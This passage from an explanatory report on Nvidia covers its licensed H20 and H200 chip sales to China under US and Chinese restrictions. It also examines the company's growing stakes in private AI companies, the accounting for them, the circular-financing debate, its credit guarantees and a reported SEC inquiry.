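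The US government partly reopened the Chinese market in August 2025 by licensing some H20 sales to certain customers there. Officials said they expected the government to receive at least 15% of the revenue, but never published a regulation requiring it. Nvidia made only about $60 million from sales under these licences, compared with $4.6 billion from the H20 in the few weeks before the ban.

By then Beijing was discouraging purchases. After American lawmakers proposed mandatory security features for AI chips, the Chinese government publicly questioned whether the H20 had built-in vulnerabilities, and Nvidia denied that it did. The fiscal 2025 report had listed an American tracking mandate as a risk, but the proposal alone gave Chinese officials a reason to warn customers against buying the chip.

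Nvidia wrote in February 2026 that it couldn't deliver a competitive data-centre chip for China that both governments would approve. It says its exclusion from the market has helped rivals build up their customers and developers. That is plausible, but Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to use Chinese chips, and might have restricted Nvidia even if Washington had been more lenient.

### The H200 sales of 2026

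The United States next offered China a much stronger chip, the H200. It matches the H100's computing power, which is nearly seven times the H20's, and has faster memory. Under its January 2026 rule, the government considers H200 licence applications case by case, and in February it granted Nvidia a licence for small quantities. The 25% tariff applied because the chips had to pass through the United States for inspection on their way from Taiwan to China. When Nvidia filed its fiscal 2026 report, it had earned nothing from the programme and did not know whether China would let the chips in.

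The American side of the process sped up. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to approve sales faster. If they are right, the slow licensing that Nvidia had complained about in February 2025 was no longer the obstacle.

Most sales were now held up waiting for Chinese approval. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that more Chinese buyers had American licences by July 2026, but deliveries remained negligible. The first chips arrived in August under individual Chinese import licences. James (2026) wrote in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each buyer's American licence was thought to allow up to 100,000 chips, most of which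 had to stay outside mainland China.

Sales then rose briefly. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H200) to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. Washington had approved ten Chinese companies as buyers, and several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. Reuters also reported that around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Nvidia can't have counted most of those as sales in that quarter, since $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips would be only $4,000 each, a small fraction of the price.

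On 15 November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also released an interim final rule on renting advanced chips remotely. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to stop buyers from getting around the controls through data centres in third countries. Companies would need licences to ship to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026). All five had been in Tier 2 of the AI Diffusion Rule. House Democrats were seeking records of an investigation into the diversion of chips through Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

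Two days after BIS released the rule, Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter included no data-centre revenue from China (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). The loss was now small relative to the company. Licensed sales to China had contributed 2% of Nvidia's revenue in the October quarter, which was $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier.

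## The stakes in private companies

Nvidia sells chips to AI companies and also buys shares in them. During fiscal 2025 its stakes in private companies, which it calls non-marketable equity securities, grew from $1.3 billion to $3.4 billion. That was a small sum for Nvidia, but the stakes passed $40 billion within the next fifteen months. Critics began to ask how much of Nvidia's revenue came from customers it had helped to finance.

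### How Nvidia values a private stake

Nvidia reports listed shares at their daily market price. Shares in private companies have no such price, and accounting rules let a small shareholder use a method called the measurement alternative. Under this method, Nvidia records the shares at cost and writes them down if they become impaired, or worth less than their recorded value. Otherwise, it changes the value only when it can observe an orderly sale of the same or a similar investment in the same company.

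Suppose Nvidia pays $100 million for 5% of a start-up, at a price that values the company at $2 billion. The start-up then triples its sales, but nobody trades its shares, so Nvidia still reports its stake at $100 million. A year later some employees sell shares to a fund at a price that values the company at $4 billion. Nvidia now reports the stake at $200 million and records an unrealised gain of $100 million, which raises its profit although it has received no cash. If a later sale valued the company at $3 billion, Nvidia would report the stake at $150 million and record a loss of $50 million.

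Nvidia can record losses on these stakes sooner than gains, because it has to write down a stake in a failing company even if nobody has sold any shares, but it can't write up a stake in a thriving one without a sale. A small sale can change the recorded value of a much larger stake. Employees often sell ordinary shares while investors hold preferred shares with extra rights, so Nvidia has to judge how similar the two are and adjust the price.

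### The figures in Note 8

The first two columns below come from the fiscal 2025 report. The third is from the following year's note, which edgar.tools' *Non-marketable Equity Securities* (2026) reproduces.

| $ million | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening balance | 288 | 1,321 | 3,387 |
| Net additions | +859 | +1,309 | +17,444 |
| Unrealised gains | +194 | +816 | +2,369 |
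| Moved to listed shares | none | none | −848 |
| Impairments and unrealised losses | −20 | −59 | −101 |
| Closing balance | 1,321 | 3,387 | 22,251 |

The balance of Nvidia's stakes in private companies more than quadrupled in fiscal 2024, almost entirely because Nvidia bought more shares. The balance rose again in fiscal 2025, and over a third of that increase came from higher valuations.

Most of those gains came from one company. In the last quarter of fiscal 2025, it completed a secondary transaction, in which existing shareholders sell to new ones, and Nvidia recorded an unrealised gain of $565 million. Nvidia doesn't name the company, and the timing isn't enough to identify it, because both OpenAI and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, arranged sales of existing shares that quarter.

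The stakes had little effect on Nvidia's results. Net gains were $757 million, or 0.9% of its pre-tax income of $84.0 billion, and the closing balance was 3% of its total assets of $111.6 billion. Adding gains on listed shares brings the year's total to about $1.0 billion, compared with the $238 million that Nvidia's *Q4FY24 CFO Commentary* gives for fiscal 2024. Nvidia excludes such gains from its adjusted ("non-GAAP") profit, which many analysts follow.

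In Note 8, Nvidia doesn't name the companies, say how many there are or say what percentage it owns of any of them. It also doesn't say how much they spend on its chips, which an investor would need to know to judge whether Nvidia was financing its own sales. Accounting rules generally require a company to disclose dealings with another business as related-party transactions only if one has significant influence over the other, and a stake of a few percent rarely confers that.

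Even a list of names would not have revealed the purchases, because Nvidia sells mostly through server makers and distributors. An AI developer that rents chips from a cloud company may never appear among Nvidia's customers.

### Which companies Nvidia owned

Other companies' announcements include some of the names. During fiscal 2025, Nvidia joined funding rounds for several developers of large AI models, including OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Cohere, and for Wayve, which makes software for self-driving cars. When xAI announced its $6 billion round in December 2024, it named Nvidia as a strategic investor and said its supercomputer already used 100,000 Nvidia chips and would soon have 200,000. Those chips cost billions of dollars, far more than the $1.3 billion Nvidia added to all its private stakes in fiscal 2025.

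Nvidia also has to file a Form 13F, a quarterly list of the US-listed shares it holds. At the end of 2024 it held shares in Arm, Applied Digital, Recursion, Nebius and WeRide. These holdings are separate from the balance in Note 8. Nvidia valued its listed holdings at $381 million in January 2025, about a ninth of the value of its private stakes.

CoreWeave is the easiest private holding to trace because it went public two months after the end of fiscal 2025. Fortune (2025) gave Nvidia's stake as 1.21%, citing CoreWeave's listing prospectus. That is probably Nvidia's share of the votes, since the founders held stock with extra voting power. Renaissance Capital (2025), a firm that researches new listings, wrote that CoreWeave sold its shares at $40, below the planned range of $47 to $55, and that Nvidia reportedly bought $250 million of the $1.5 billion offering.

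Nvidia's next 13F listed about 24.2 million CoreWeave shares. If Nvidia bought 6.25 million of them in the offering, it owned about 17.9 million before the offering. Those shares were nearly 4% of the company and worth roughly $720 million at the offer price.

According to the fiscal 2026 note, Nvidia moved $848 million from private stakes to listed shares that year because the shares had begun to trade publicly. If the whole amount was CoreWeave stock, Nvidia had been carrying the stake at about $47 a share, more than investors paid in the public offering, and CoreWeave had made up about a quarter of the balance of private stakes in January 2025.

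### The risks Nvidia disclosed

In its risk factors, Nvidia warns that many of its investments are illiquid when it makes them and that it may lose some or all of the money it invests. It also warns that its portfolio is concentrated in particular industries, so trouble in one of them could cause several losses at once. It doesn't say that the same trouble would probably reduce its chip sales. *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026) later quoted James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, who called Nvidia "double exposed" because a fall in AI spending would hurt both its sales and the value of its stakes.

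Nvidia reports that competition regulators in China, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the European Union had asked for information about its business, including how it allocates its supply of chips and its investments in and partnerships with companies that develop foundation models (large, general-purpose AI models). These subjects are related because, when chips are scarce, a supplier that owns part of one developer has a reason to serve that developer before its rivals. A request for information is not an accusation, and Nvidia doesn't report any finding that it had done this.

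In the notes, Nvidia also discloses $10.9 billion of commitments under multi-year cloud-service agreements, up from $3.5 billion a year earlier. Under these contracts, Nvidia rents computing power from cloud companies, many of which run Nvidia chips. It says it needs the capacity for research and for DGX Cloud, its service for renting computing power to customers. The commitments were more than three times as large as Nvidia's private stakes. Like the stakes, they can support a customer, because a cloud company with a long Nvidia contract can more easily borrow money to buy chips.

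Nvidia doesn't name the providers in that note, but CoreWeave's later filings identify CoreWeave as one of them. *NVIDIA, The Fourth House*, a newsletter analysis of both companies' filings by capefearadvisors, reports that Nvidia paid CoreWeave $326 million for computing services in 2025. CoreWeave discloses the relationship in its proxy statement, where companies must describe dealings with any owner of more than 5% of a class of shares. It doesn't list Nvidia as a related party in its accounts, because the accounting test for related parties depends on influence.

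### Growth after fiscal 2025

In fiscal 2026 Nvidia added $17.4 billion to its stakes in private companies, thirteen times as much as the year before. In November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. At the same time, Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft that runs on Nvidia's systems.

The OpenAI investment took longer. In September 2025 the two companies signed a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI installed its systems. In its fiscal 2026 filing five months later, Nvidia said it was still "finalizing" an agreement and warned that there might not be one, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). Two days after that filing, OpenAI announced a $30 billion investment from Nvidia.

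Nvidia's stakes in private companies had reached $42.3 billion by 26 April 2026, according to capefearadvisors. The company also held $39.1 billion of listed shares and had committed to invest $27 billion more during the fiscal year.

The gains also became important to Nvidia's profit. Nvidia's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary* reports $5.6 billion of other income for the quarter, mainly from unrealised gains, including on its shares in the chipmaker Intel. In the next quarter, unrealised gains were about $16 billion, more than a fifth of pre-tax profit. Most of this came from listed shares, which Nvidia could sell more easily, but $2.6 billion came from private companies.

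Nvidia then reported a $1.0 billion loss on its private stakes for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, though gains on listed shares more than offset it. Osmonbekov found that Nvidia had spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in nine months, nearly twelve times as much as in the same months of 2025. This was almost as much as the $61.2 billion it spent buying back its own shares. The $58.1 billion covers both listed and private companies, but Nvidia says its investments focus on leading AI developers, companies that finance infrastructure and other private companies.

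### Does Nvidia pay for its own sales?

Critics call it circular financing when Nvidia invests in a company that then spends the money on Nvidia's chips. For example, Nvidia might buy $1 billion of shares in a start-up, and the start-up might spend the whole amount on chips that cost Nvidia $250 million to make, in line with Nvidia's gross margin of about 75%. Nvidia would report $1 billion of revenue and $750 million of gross profit, and it would own shares that it values at $1 billion. But its cash would have fallen by $250 million, so in effect it would have exchanged chips for shares.

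Such an exchange is not improper, and it may be a good one if the start-up succeeds. But the revenue is weaker evidence of demand than usual, since no outsider has paid for the chips. If the start-up fails, Nvidia writes off the shares under other income and excludes the loss from its adjusted profit, while the original sale stays in revenue. A price cut would also have helped the start-up, but it would have lowered Nvidia's revenue and margin immediately.

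Nvidia has invested in some of its customers. In the letter that opens its *Annual Review* (2026), the company says it has diversified its customer base and names Anthropic, Meta, Cursor, Perplexity, Thinking Machines Lab, Reflection and Skild. Nvidia had invested in all of them except Meta.

Nvidia answered its critics in a memo to analysts in November 2025. It said its investments were a small fraction of its revenue and that the companies in its portfolio earned most of their own revenue from other customers. It also rejected a comparison with Lucent, a telephone-equipment maker that in the late 1990s lent customers money to buy its products and suffered when they couldn't repay. Nvidia said it did not rely on such financing to increase sales.

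Nvidia's argument that the sums were small was right for fiscal 2025. Net additions to private stakes came to 1% of revenue, so even if investees had spent all of that money on chips, it could not have funded much of Nvidia's growth. The argument was still reasonable when Nvidia wrote the memo, because it had spent $4.95 billion on shares in the nine months to October 2025, about 3% of its revenue. In the same months of 2026, it spent $58.1 billion, about 20% of revenue, which is no longer small. Some of that went to companies that don't buy Nvidia's chips, so the total isn't an estimate of circular sales.

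Nvidia's second argument, that its investees have customers of their own, matters more now. Nvidia is making an ordinary investment in a growing business if a developer earns enough from its users to pay for its chips, but if the developer depends on new investors every year, Nvidia's sales depend on them too. About half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue comes from the largest cloud companies, which can pay from their own profits, although some of them also rent capacity to the developers that Nvidia finances.

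CoreWeave provides evidence for both sides. In January 2026 it sold Nvidia $2 billion of shares. Under a linked agreement, CoreWeave plans to use Nvidia's financial strength to obtain land and power for more than 5 gigawatts of data centres by 2030, according to Davis Polk's *CoreWeave $2 billion equity raise and collaboration framework with NVIDIA*. Yet by March CoreWeave's equipment in service had cost $31.4 billion and the company owed lenders $25.1 billion, so Nvidia's investment had paid for only a small part of the equipment.

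But CoreWeave was paying 10% or more on over half of that debt. The newsletter estimates that each dollar CoreWeave spends on equipment returns 77 to 99 cents over six years, before interest. If this is right, the company can't replace its chips without raising more money. The estimate depends heavily on how long the chips last, and CoreWeave would do better if customers kept renting them after six years.

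### Guarantees, and the SEC's inquiry

Nvidia has also begun to support customers without buying their shares. Colette Kress, its finance chief, told analysts on 17 November 2026 that its credit guarantees had reached $118 billion, Osmonbekov reports. Of this, $105 billion supports one data-centre project in Ohio that will use Nvidia's equipment. Under a guarantee, Nvidia pays only if the customer can't meet its obligations, so it may never spend the money. Guarantees are closer than share purchases to what Lucent did, because Nvidia takes on the risk that its customers will default. Separately, Nvidia had $32 billion of future commitments to smaller cloud companies that buy its chips and rent them out.

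Kress said that Nvidia would be "disciplined and selective in our support". Estrada (2026) writes in *With Jensen Huang back as CEO* that Kress had reportedly raised concerns inside the company that spring about how it chose the borrowers and valued its guarantees. Kathryn Harrigan of Columbia Business School told Estrada that Nvidia's support for buyers makes it harder to tell how strong demand for its chips would be otherwise.

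The same month, newspapers reported that the SEC was investigating Nvidia. The inquiry may concern whether the company misled investors, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in EconoTimes' *Nvidia Names Interim CEO; WSJ Reports SEC Inquiry* (2026). Reuters reported that it concerns possible accounting issues. Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* noted that the inquiry was at an early stage and could end without charges. None of these reports establishes that the SEC is examining Nvidia's stakes, its guarantees or its sales to companies it has invested in. Nvidia's switch from reporting revenue by billing location to reporting it by customer headquarters has also drawn scrutiny, but nobody has shown that the inquiry concerns that change.
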